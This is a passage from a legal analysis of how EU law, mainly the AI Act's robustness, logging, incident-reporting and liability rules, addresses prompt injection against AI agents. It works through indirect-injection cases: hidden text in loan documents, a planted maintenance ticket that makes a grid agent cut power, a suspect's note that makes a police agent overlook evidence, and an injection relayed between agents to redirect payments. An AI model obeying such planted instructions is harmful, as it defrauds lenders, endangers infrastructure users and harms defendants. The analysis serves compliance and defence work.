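| Testing (2(g)) | Thresholds, logs, and dated and signed reports, including failed runs |
| Cybersecurity measures (2(h)) | Typed fields, fixed emails, alerts and the daily lending cap |
| Limits and foreseeable harm (3) | Forgeries that contradict nothing else |
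| Risk management (5) | The threat list and the reasons for accepting what remains |
| Standards (7) | Those applied, and the bank's own solutions where none exist |
| Monitoring plan (9) | What staff check after release, and how often |

Smaller firms can supply these elements on a simplified form that the Commission must create and notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps". Law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies above the small-business limits with fewer than 750 staff and an annual turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A small vendor of police software could use the form, though it would still need the same test results.

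Article 12 requires the agent to record events automatically. To reconstruct a manipulation, the bank needs the original document, both readings of it, the model version, the result of each check and the action that followed. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A borrower who deceived the agent may keep paying for a year before defaulting, so the bank should choose a longer period that it can justify under data protection law. The logs also contain the planted text, which could mislead another agent that reads them.

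In the instructions for use, the provider tells deployers what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested and what could reduce them. An agent vendor should list in them the data sources and tools that its tests covered. If a customer then connects an untested inbox, the vendor can show that this use falls outside the instructions.

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep with the technical documentation for ten years. It also affixes the CE marking, in digital form for software, and registers the agent. The loan agent is registered in the public part of the EU database, infrastructure systems under point 2 in national registers, and police systems in the closed section of the EU database.

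### What a bank can fold into its existing files

Banks already have to document their governance under financial services law, and the AI Act lets them reuse much of that work:

| Duty | What the bank may do |
|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | Rely on its governance under financial services law, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Combine it with risk procedures that other EU law requires |
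| Documentation and logs (Articles 18 and 19) | Keep them among its financial services records |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Build it into existing monitoring, if the protection is equivalent |
| Monitoring as a deployer (Article 26) | Rely on its governance under financial services law |

The exceptions in the first row deal most directly with attacks. A bank's existing model-risk file may show that its scoring formula predicts defaults well, but it is unlikely to cover what happens when an applicant submits text aimed at the document reader, so the bank needs to write that part from scratch.

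### The European standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the technical standards for the high-risk requirements. National members comment on a draft standard during a public enquiry, which is usually followed by a formal vote. The table shows the status of the standards on 5 December 2026.

| Subject | Number | Status | Prompt injection or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
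| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Approved in June; cited in the Official Journal in October | Covers the provider's organisation, not particular attacks |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; main enquiry ended on 30 July | Requires criteria for acceptable risk but sets no levels |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft; enquiry ended on 30 July | Defines direct and indirect prompt injection |
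| Robustness | None identified | Not on Luxembourg's July list of main standards | – |

The formal vote on the quality standard closed on 11 June, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the enquiry dates for the two drafts. Germany held its own enquiry on the risk management draft until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN. A copy of that draft costs at least €173.40.

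*AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), from the Luxembourg government's quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists no European standard on robustness. An older Portail Qualité list gave the number prEN 18229-2 to a standard on accuracy and robustness, but the 2026 list gives that number to one on transparency. The 2026 list covers only major standards, so the work on robustness may continue under another number. In the meantime, a provider can consult ISO/IEC 24029, a published international series on the robustness of neural networks that is also on the list.

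CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, leaves acceptable risk levels to the provider but requires objective criteria for them and a risk management file that includes the test plan. It covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself. It defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. A provider could therefore argue that it need not adopt a defence that exists only as a laboratory prototype, though that argument weakens once competitors start using the defence.

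The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is the most relevant to planted instructions. It defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes, such as documents, web content and retrieved information. The applicant's white text fits this definition. The draft's definition of data poisoning also includes data used while the system is running or retrieving information, so it could cover false entries in a knowledge base or an agent's notes, which the Act's wording on training data does not clearly cover. Its definition of cybersecurity risk includes loss to an organisation, so the bank's bad loan belongs in this part of the file even though the risk management standard leaves it out.

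The draft gives less guidance on defences. It divides its measures against the threats listed in Article 15(5) into five stages, from prevention to control. It covers threats to generative AI, including large language models, in one undivided section of about a page, and has no separate chapter on tools, permissions or agents. Nannini and colleagues had found in April that the draft standards did not use "agent" as a category. Neutral wording is fine for a definition, but a provider that wants a list of safeguards for an agent that can send emails will probably need other sources.

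The draft has testing sections on what the tester assumes the attacker knows, red-team testing, acceptance criteria and events that call for new tests. These are the right subjects, and a bank could already organise its test report under the same headings. The draft also accepts that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and it allows alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies them in its documentation.

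The final text may be published before anyone has dealt with the criticism. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it for prEN 18282, the standard could be published unchanged even if a national member asked for more on prompt injection. Outsiders may also find it hard to learn why. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that the Ombudswoman has asked the Commission to address the transparency of this work.

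### What the presumption of conformity is worth

A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means an authority must treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless the authority can show otherwise. The presumption requires more than publication by CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard reflects the Act, then submits its reference to the Official Journal.

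So far, only the quality management standard can give a presumption of conformity, and there is some doubt about even that. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The amended Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, which suggests that the legislators saw no gap, and an authority is unlikely to object. Either way, a certificate for good procedures would not prove that the loan agent resists a hidden sentence.

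Without a cited standard, the provider has to show compliance directly. For the loan agent, this means naming the measure that meets each phrase of Article 15 and attaching the evidence. The provider can still assess itself, because internal control under points 2 to 8 does not depend on standards. But it has to make more of the case for compliance itself, and two careful providers may reach different conclusions. The Commission could adopt common specifications if the standards remain late or inadequate.

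A provider may also cite standards that carry no presumption of conformity. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes ETSI EN 304 223, a standard published by Europe's telecommunications standards institute. It sets baseline security requirements and lists indirect prompt injection among the risks. Following it would help the bank show that it had considered accepted practice. The bank should record which edition it used. It should also record that it compared its file with the May draft of prEN 18282, since the final version may differ.

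### When the Cyber Resilience Act helps

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies place on the EU market and that can connect to a device or network. This includes remote processing if the manufacturer designed it and the product needs it to work. The Act excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially and several products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, cars and aircraft. It also generally excludes online services that are not part of a covered product.

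The police agent would therefore be covered if the vendor sells it as software for the force's own servers. The grid agent would be covered if it comes with a program the operator installs, but perhaps not if the operator only uses it through a web browser. The bank's home-built agent is not covered.

For a covered product, the European Union's new Article 42(3) repeats in the AI Act a rule that was already in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if three conditions hold:

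1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that Act's requirements.
3. The declaration of conformity under that Act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition prevents the rule from becoming a loophole. The grid vendor still has to test its agent against instructions in maintenance tickets, so the main thing it avoids is a second set of paperwork.

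Some agents call a language model that another company runs. The vendor did not design that remote service, so it is doubtful whether it is part of the vendor's product. The declaration might then cover everything except the component most likely to follow a planted instruction. A careful vendor would test the complete agent and describe the model as an outside dependency.

The timing is also slightly awkward, because the Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027, nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. Standards supporting that Act have only begun to appear, and the first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

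### The loan agent's robustness file

The core of the bank's file is a set of claims that someone could prove wrong. The table is written as if the redesigned agent passed the tests described earlier, and it includes the objection a good reviewer would probably raise.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakness a reviewer would raise |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text changes a recorded figure in fewer than 2% of attempts | 300 manipulated applications without a success; threshold dated before the first run | The 300 may be variations on a few files, or old attacks that the model already resists |
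| Skilled attackers found no reliable method | Report on who attacked, for how long, and what they knew | The attackers were colleagues, or stopped after two days |
| The document reader cannot leak customer data | List of permissions; test with a hostile program in the reader's place | Someone may add a tool later; error messages may carry data |
| Invisible text does not affect the score | Comparison of the PDF's text with an image of each page | A visible instruction could corrupt both readings |
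| An applicant cannot hide missed payments | The program uses the higher of the reader's and the register's figures | Some lenders may not report to the register, and it does not confirm income |
| Officers notice manipulated files | Timed trial with altered applications mixed into normal work | The officers knew about the trial and had more time than usual |
| The bank can limit a successful attack | Daily lending cap; exercise in which staff switched off automatic lending | A patient gang could stay below the cap |
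| The tested agent is the one in use | Model version, settings and instructions recorded in the run logs | The supplier can send some requests to another model |
| The defences do not harm honest applicants | Referral and waiting times for different groups | Some groups are too small for reliable figures |

The bank should answer each objection in the file or admit that it cannot. For income, it might accept that a good forged payslip will sometimes succeed and point to the €5,000 limit. An admitted weakness, with a reason for accepting it, is easier to defend than a claim of complete protection, especially after an attack.

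### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The plan for doing so is part of the technical documentation. Article 72(3) originally required the Commission to impose a template for the plan, but the amended version calls for guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Annex III rules apply three months after that deadline, so a provider would be unwise to wait for the guidance.

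Successful attacks are hard to find because a deceived agent produces an ordinary-looking loan. At the rates assumed earlier, two or three attacks a year succeed among the bank's 12,000 applications. If officers rechecked 200 random files every month, they would cover a fifth of all applications and find a successful attack about once every two years. Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch applicants who cheat, though they are still useful for measuring everyday errors.

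The bank can detect manipulation better by looking where it leaves traces. It can reopen the file of every borrower who defaults within months, search stored documents for passages addressed to an AI system, and compare applications that share a phrase, address or bank account. It should also rerun its collection of past attacks every month and follow security notices from the model's supplier. A vendor does not hold its customers' files, so its contract should require customers to send it examples of suspected attacks.

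### Which manipulations the provider must report

Article 73 requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the market surveillance authority. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
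- serious harm to property or the environment.

The normal reporting deadline is 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death and 2 days for an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. Providers under the AI Office's exclusive competence report to that office instead.

A successful manipulation is therefore not reportable merely because it succeeded. The outcome decides, as these cases show on the most natural reading of the definition:

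| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A loan agent follows a hidden sentence, but an officer corrects the score | No | None of the listed results follows |
| The bank automatically lends €4,000 to someone it should have refused | No | The loss is small and purely financial |
| A loan agent emails a victim's credit record to an identity thief | Probably | It probably involves a breach of data protection law |
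| A false register entry makes the agent refuse a solvent applicant | Arguable | It depends on whether the bank broke a duty, such as keeping data accurate |
| A planted ticket makes the grid agent cut power to a town for three hours, without injury or damage | Probably not | The disruption is serious but not irreversible |
| The same ticket makes the agent destroy a large transformer | Probably | This is serious harm to property |
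| A suspect's note makes a high-risk police agent hide evidence, and prosecutors charge an innocent person | Probably | It may breach EU rules on fair criminal proceedings |

A manipulation that causes no injury, rights breach, lasting disruption or serious damage, as in the second case, is very probably not reportable under Article 73. One could argue otherwise because the AI Act itself aims to protect fundamental rights, so an agent that breaches Article 15 might be breaching a duty of the kind in the third bullet. But on that reading almost any failure of a high-risk system would be a serious incident, and the rest of the list would have little purpose. The incident also has to *lead to* the breach, which suggests a further consequence beyond the system's own defect. The Commission's guidance on serious incidents could still change the borderline cases.

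A bank's reporting duty may be narrower still. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73(9) limits its reports to breaches of fundamental-rights law. DORA's incident reporting may count as equivalent, though it covers major technology incidents and would not cover a single deceptive application.

Other duties can apply when Article 73 does not. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its agent no longer meets the requirements must correct it immediately, and must tell the authority if the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The €4,000 loan could reveal such a risk if the same trick would let a stranger damage someone else's credit score. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of products on the market to send an early warning within 24 hours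 of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, even if no one has been harmed. The grid vendor may therefore have to report an attack that the bank could leave unreported.

Investigators need the agent as it was when it failed. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before altering the agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. After a leak, the bank should stop automatic lending, save the model settings, logs and documents, report the leak, and only then install a fix.

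### What deployers must do

When a vendor supplies the agent, Article 26 requires the customer to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene, monitor the agent, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the customer has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the vendor and the authority and suspend use. If it discovers a serious incident, it must tell the vendor first and then the authority.

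A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, but a bank statement with a hidden sentence is still relevant to a loan application. Protection against the hidden sentence therefore depends mainly on the provider's design and on the deployer following the provider's instructions for use, for example by not giving the agent an extra email account.

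Deployers of Annex III systems that help make decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is in use. Applicants can then question the result, but dishonest ones also learn that hidden text might be worth trying.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These deployers include public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Infrastructure systems under point 2 of Annex III are exempt. The assessment covers who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the agent and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. A bank's assessment should include people whose stolen identities are used to apply for loans, since they may not know that the agent exists.

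Under the amended Article 27, the AI Office must provide a questionnaire, and the deployer may refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of repeating the analysis. But an assessment that a bank wrote for its old scoring software is unlikely to mention planted instructions.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. A new model, tool or memory can easily qualify:

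| Change to the loan agent | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model update that the initial assessment planned for, and that passes the planned tests | No | The bank foresaw the change and how to check it |
| Switch to a model that the plan does not cover | Probably | The earlier tests no longer show how the agent resists attacks |
| New tool for changing applicants' contact details | Probably | Attackers gain a new way to cause harm |
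| New free-text memory shared between cases | Probably | One applicant's text can influence another's case |
| More typed notes in the existing memory | No | The agent is working as the bank assessed it |
| Spelling correction in a fixed email | No | It does not affect compliance |
| Use of the agent to assess job applicants | Yes | The intended purpose changes |

The word "affects" is hard to interpret in the definition of substantial modification. The safer reading is that a change affects compliance if the existing evidence no longer supports the claims in the file. A provider cannot assume that replacing a model with a better one leaves compliance intact, because it does not know that the new model is better in its own agent until it has tested it. For a provider under internal control, the tests are the expensive part of a new assessment. Once it has run them, it gains little by arguing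 that it need not sign a new declaration, unless it hopes to keep the exemption for systems already in use.

Planning changes in advance is more useful. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes the provider determined in advance from counting as substantial modifications. The loan agent does not learn that way, but the general definition of substantial modification also excludes foreseen changes. The plan needs to be specific, because a line such as "the bank may replace the language model" would let the bank exempt almost any change. A credible plan names the kind of update, the tests and thresholds it must pass, the person who approves it, and how staff will restore the old version if it fails.

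Urgent security repairs belong in the plan too. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, security updates that reduce risk and do not change a product's purpose are not substantial modifications, but the AI Act has no equivalent statement. If an attack forces the bank to rewrite its standing instructions overnight, that unplanned repair could in theory require a new assessment before the agent goes back into service. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the point. Until then, the bank can describe emergency repairs in its initial assessment, with a short set of tests to run before automatic lending restarts and the full set to run afterwards.

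## Where EU law leaves manipulation unaddressed

Under the AI Act, only providers of high-risk agents have a duty to make their agents resist manipulation. An invoice-paying agent that is not high-risk can therefore be easy to deceive without its provider breaching that duty, and the owner of a website that carries planted instructions has no such duty. Other EU laws help in some of these cases. They protect banks and electricity companies fairly well, but do much less for small firms and criminal defendants.

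### Harmful agents outside Annex III

Payment, trading, grid-forecasting and evidence-search agents are normally outside Annex III because they don't score people, directly protect infrastructure or judge evidence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) that an agent may still come under several overlapping laws, depending on what it does, where it operates and who uses it. The main ones for security are DORA and NIS2.

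The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and include security terms in contracts with technology suppliers. DORA does not mention AI agents, but it covers risks to any tool or process that depends on technology, which includes a bank's payment agent.

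Whether DORA treats a manipulation as an incident depends on how the manipulation works. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice makes a bank's agent change a supplier's account number. The attacker has corrupted the bank's records, which is a security incident. If the invoice is instead a good forgery with no hidden instruction, the bank's systems have worked normally with false information. That looks like ordinary fraud, against which DORA adds little protection.

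DORA also requires less proof than Article 15 of the AI Act. The financial firm must manage the risk, but nobody has to set a threshold for resistance to planted text or show before release that the agent resists it. The largest firms must have testers attack their live systems at least every three years. Those testers could send the agent hostile documents, but DORA doesn't require them to.

MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, adds a safeguard for trading agents by requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders. A limit on order size applies whatever the agent has read, so it caps the damage from both false news stories and planted instructions.

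NIS2, the network security directive, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, transport and telecoms. They must take proportionate measures against risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers. For a grid operator with a forecasting agent, these risks clearly include a break-in that alters meter data, and probably also an instruction planted in an engineer's notes. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, meaning one that could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. A distorted forecast that costs the operator a day's trading profit may not meet that threshold.

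Many users of agents are outside both laws. For example, a furniture maker whose agent pays suppliers is not a financial firm, and NIS2 does not cover furniture making. NIS2 also excludes public bodies that do law enforcement work. Data protection law requires police to keep personal data accurate and secure, but the suspect's planted note makes the agent overlook some of the messages on his phone without changing any of them. A 2012 EU directive gives defendants the right to see the material evidence, which is more useful, but the defence lawyer then has the same 200,000 items to read.

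| Agent | Who is exposed | Other law | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent at a bank | The bank and its customers | DORA | Covers planted instructions; adds little against a good forgery |
| Payment agent at a furniture maker | The company and its suppliers | Cyber Resilience Act, if the vendor sells the agent as software | Requires a secure product, but puts no duty on the company using it |
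| Trading agent | The firm, its clients and other traders | DORA and MiFID II | Order limits cap the loss |
| Grid-forecasting agent | The operator and its customers | NIS2 | Covers the operator's security; the vendor need not prove resistance |
| Evidence-search agent | Defendants and victims of crime | Data protection law for police; the right to see evidence | Depends on someone finding what the agent missed |

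### Websites, tools and data feeds

An agent's provider has to prepare for a hostile comment on a discussion forum, but the AI Act doesn't require the forum's owner to prevent or remove it. Leaving the owner without this duty is partly reasonable, since the owner can't know which agents will visit or what they can do. It makes less sense to leave out a company that sells a tool or data feed specifically for agents.

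When the agent is high-risk, Article 25(4) requires such suppliers to agree in writing with the provider on the help the provider needs to comply. That help must be based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*.

For the loan agent, the bank could use these agreements to ask for different things from each supplier:

- The model's developer would disclose known attacks, give notice before changing the model, and say when another model answers instead.
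- The supplier of the document reader would explain how it treats invisible text.
- The credit register would provide a way to confirm a disputed entry, if its data feed counts as a service used in the agent.

These agreements help the provider defend the agent, but Article 25(4) does not require the supplier's own product to resist manipulation. A supplier could disclose that its tool passes on every hidden instruction, leaving the provider to handle the risk. A small vendor may also struggle to get detailed terms from a large model developer, despite the new fines. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which small vendors could cite when negotiating.

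The exception for free and open-source tools removes even this help in many cases. *Recital 89* only encourages their developers to publish documentation, such as model cards and data sheets. The exception protects volunteers, who would otherwise have to assist every provider that used their work. But a provider that connects its agent to an open-source email tool has to find the tool's weaknesses itself.

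Article 25(4) also doesn't apply to a supplier of an agent that isn't high-risk, or to a web page the agent happens to read. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to deal with notices of illegal content but not to search for it. Whether a planted comment is illegal depends largely on criminal law.

### What criminal law adds

One Member State suggested banning AI systems that develop or distribute malware. The European Commission replied that existing EU law, including Directive 2013/40/EU, seemed to cover the risks sufficiently. That directive requires Member States to punish attacks on information systems. The exchange is in the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses.

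The directive fits break-ins better than planted text. Its offence of illegal access requires the attacker to get past a security measure, whereas the loan applicant sent a document the bank had asked for. Illegal system interference requires serious hindrance of the system, but a deceived agent usually keeps running. Illegal data interference fits planted text better, because someone who tricks an agent into changing an account number has arguably altered the data without permission. A 2019 directive on payment fraud also covers people who obtain money by entering data into a system without the right to do so.

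National fraud law will often cover the loan applicant, but probably not the suspect who wrote a note on his own phone or someone who posts truthful but one-sided reviews.

Criminal law can deter attackers whom the police can identify, but an anonymous attacker abroad has little to fear. If a stranger plants text on a website, the site's owner has usually committed no offence. Criminal law also does not make the agent more resistant to manipulation.

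### Agents with different owners

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent receives invoices from a supplier's billing agent. A criminal plants an instruction in a delivery company's tracking page, and the delivery company's agent reads it and tells the billing agent that the supplier has a new bank account. The billing agent updates its invoices and the purchasing agent pays them, so the manufacturer loses its money even though its own agent never read the planted instruction.

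None of these agents is high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them. Even if the purchasing agent were high-risk, its provider could not inspect the other two companies' instructions, test their agents or see their logs. The provider could make its own agent refuse to change an account number without confirmation, which would have stopped this theft. But it could not make the delivery company's agent safer, or discover that the manipulation started there.

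The Act places its duties on the provider and deployer of each system. The supplier's agent is not a component of the purchasing agent, so Article 25(4) doesn't require the two companies to exchange information about failures. If the agents find each other while running, the companies may not have a contract. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) raise the same problem for model developers in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, asking how a developer should address a risk that only emerges when agents interact and no single output is harmful.

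DORA and NIS2 help where they require a company to check its suppliers, but these checks usually cover direct suppliers one at a time, so the delivery company might never appear in the manufacturer's risk assessment. Companies can reduce the risk with contracts that require agents to sign their messages and staff to confirm changes of bank details by another channel. But a signature proves only which agent sent a message, so the hijacked delivery agent's false message would still have had a valid signature.

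### The underlying model

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply whether or not the agent built on the model is high-risk, so they are the part of the Act most likely to help the furniture maker's payment agent.

Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand their capabilities and limitations, with an exception for some open-source models. Those limitations could include a tendency to follow instructions in documents the model reads, but the Act does not list attack success rates among the required items.

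The most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. The four main duties, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises them, concern:

- evaluating the model, including adversarial tests
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks
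- monitoring, reporting and addressing serious incidents
- protecting the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the purpose of adversarial testing is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, not to test for planted instructions in general. The Act's definition of those risks, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires a significant effect on the Union market that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". One bad loan falls far short of this, but a single phrase that hijacked every agent built on a popular model could qualify, since thousands of companies would be vulnerable at once.

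A developer might object that planted instructions don't qualify, because small models follow them too and the risk must also be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The better answer is that the capabilities determine the harm, since a weak model may fail to carry out a planted command, whereas a strong one can spend hours using tools to do so. Still, the objection is plausible enough that a developer could test only for large-scale misuse and claim to have met its duty. The cybersecurity duty doesn't resolve this, because it mainly concerns theft of the model and attacks on the computers that run it.

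The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance, gets a little closer. Its four specified systemic risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Hijacked agents are not a separate category. The European Commission lists the passages it considers relevant to agents:

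| Part of the Code's safety and security chapter | What it concerns | Use against a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Safe ecosystems of agents, for example through model identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring | Could help trace a manipulation between companies |
| Appendix 1.3.1, points 5 and 7 | Ability to act autonomously and plan ahead | Helps estimate what an attacker could do with the model |
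| Appendix 1.3.3, points 1, 4 and 12 | Access to tools, level of human oversight, interaction with other AI systems | Covers the conditions that make hijacking dangerous |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | How testers should draw out the model's abilities | Supports testing the model with tools, as an agent would use it |

Measure 5.1 lists the ecosystem techniques as examples, so a developer can choose other mitigations. Gardhouse and Oueslati also object that the Code acknowledges risks from interacting agents but does not specify what mitigation those risks require or whether model developers are responsible for them.

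The systemic-risk duties also do not cover some of the models that need attention. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues described showed that some models are much easier to manipulate than the leading ones. A company that builds its agent on a smaller model may therefore start with weaker resistance and get less help from the Act, although the *INFUSE* results suggest that size alone does not reliably predict resistance.

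### Who pays when an agent is deceived

The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products released after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defect even if they were not at fault. An injured person could use it against the vendor of any agent, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

Several rules in the revised Product Liability Directive are well suited to manipulated agents. The safety that people may expect of a product includes meeting safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability because a third party exploited a weakness in the product. If a contractor plants a ticket that makes a defective grid agent energise a line, and an engineer is injured, the engineer can claim full compensation from the agent's vendor.

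A court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement. In his Substack post *AI Agents Under EU Law: what providers actually have to do*, Adam Leon Smith, one of Nannini's co-authors, describes non-compliance with Article 15 as strong evidence of a defect. A claimant can't use that argument against the provider of an agent outside the high-risk category, and may instead have to prove that people could reasonably expect the agent to resist the manipulative text. This will be harder to prove when the kind of attack is new.

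Manufacturers also have defences. A manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Gori was discussing models that escape during tests, and a vendor that sold a payment agent could hardly use this defence. The vendor could instead argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the agent. That argument should fail for hidden instructions in documents, because researchers have described them for years.

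The directive's main limitation is the kind of damage it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, or destruction of private data. Most losses from deceived agents are financial. These are the likely results:

| Event | Who bears the loss first | Possible redress |
|---|---|---|
| The loan agent approves a bad loan | The bank | A fraud claim against the borrower; a contract claim against a vendor |
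| The furniture maker's agent pays a criminal | The furniture maker | A contract claim against the vendor, if its terms allow one |
| The loan agent leaks a credit record | The customer | Compensation from the bank under data protection law, if its security was inadequate |
| The grid agent injures an engineer | The engineer | The Product Liability Directive, and national rules on workplace accidents |
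| The case-file agent hides evidence and an innocent person goes to prison | The defendant | National law on the state's liability |

The furniture maker is in the weakest position. Payment law generally requires a bank to refund payments its customer did not authorise, but the bank will reply that the customer's own agent ordered this one. The vendor's contract may exclude liability for lost money. In the case of the three linked agents, the furniture maker could also sue the delivery company for negligence, but it would have to prove what the delivery company's agent read and how the false account number reached its own agent.

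The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made such fault easier to prove. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the German MEP Axel Voss has accused the Commission of neglecting liability, and that other MEPs have proposed adding liability provisions to address gaps in the Act. New rules on proof would help the manufacturer more than another test requirement would, because the manufacturer's difficulty is finding out what happened inside other companies' agents.

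### The case for extending the existing Act

Soares reports that a Commission spokesperson, responding to a call for a pause in AI development, said the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told her that the legal powers exist but that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and expertise to use them. Nannini and colleagues also think the existing framework addresses the risks of agents in principle.

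Without new legislation, the Commission can issue guidelines and adopt delegated acts. Guidelines can explain how existing duties apply, for example that Article 15 covers planted instructions, but they can't create duties. Delegated acts can add uses to Annex III. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for both to keep the Act's safeguards effective as technology changes.

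A delegated act can add a use to Annex III only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of the uses already listed. Evidence search and grid forecasting meet the first condition and might meet the second. A furniture maker's payment agent meets neither, because paying suppliers belongs to none of the areas and the typical harm is a commercial loss. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to cover it. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new or wider areas.

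The Commission must review the uses listed in Annex III every year. Its first report, of May 2026, proposed no changes to the list and did not single out agents for monitoring. Most Member States that replied thought it too early to amend the list. Several respondents to a consultation wanted point 2 to include systems that keep infrastructure reliable, as well as safety components. That change would probably cover grid-forecasting agents. The Commission said the area needed further monitoring.

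The report's evidence on incidents is of little use for assessing manipulation. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents, drawn mostly from news reports, from January 2024 to May 2025, before many companies were using agents. The news does not normally cover a loan applicant who deceives a bank, and the bank may not know it was deceived. If the next review relies on the same kind of database, it will probably find few such cases again. Banks' fraud records and incident reports under DORA would be better sources, although DORA requires reports only of major incidents.

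### The case for rules of their own

Gardhouse and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. As in their longer paper with Kolt, they object that the Act's list of attacks and its idea of accuracy fit agents poorly. They also argue that Article 14's stop button depends on there being a safe state to return to, which an agent may not have once it has sent a payment.

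Their proposals are more modest than their title suggests, and all are possible under the existing Act. They want technical standards that address agents explicitly, starting with human oversight, data management and accuracy in open-ended tasks. They also want AI Office guidance on how model developers should assess the agents others will build, prevent loss of control and handle interactions between agents.

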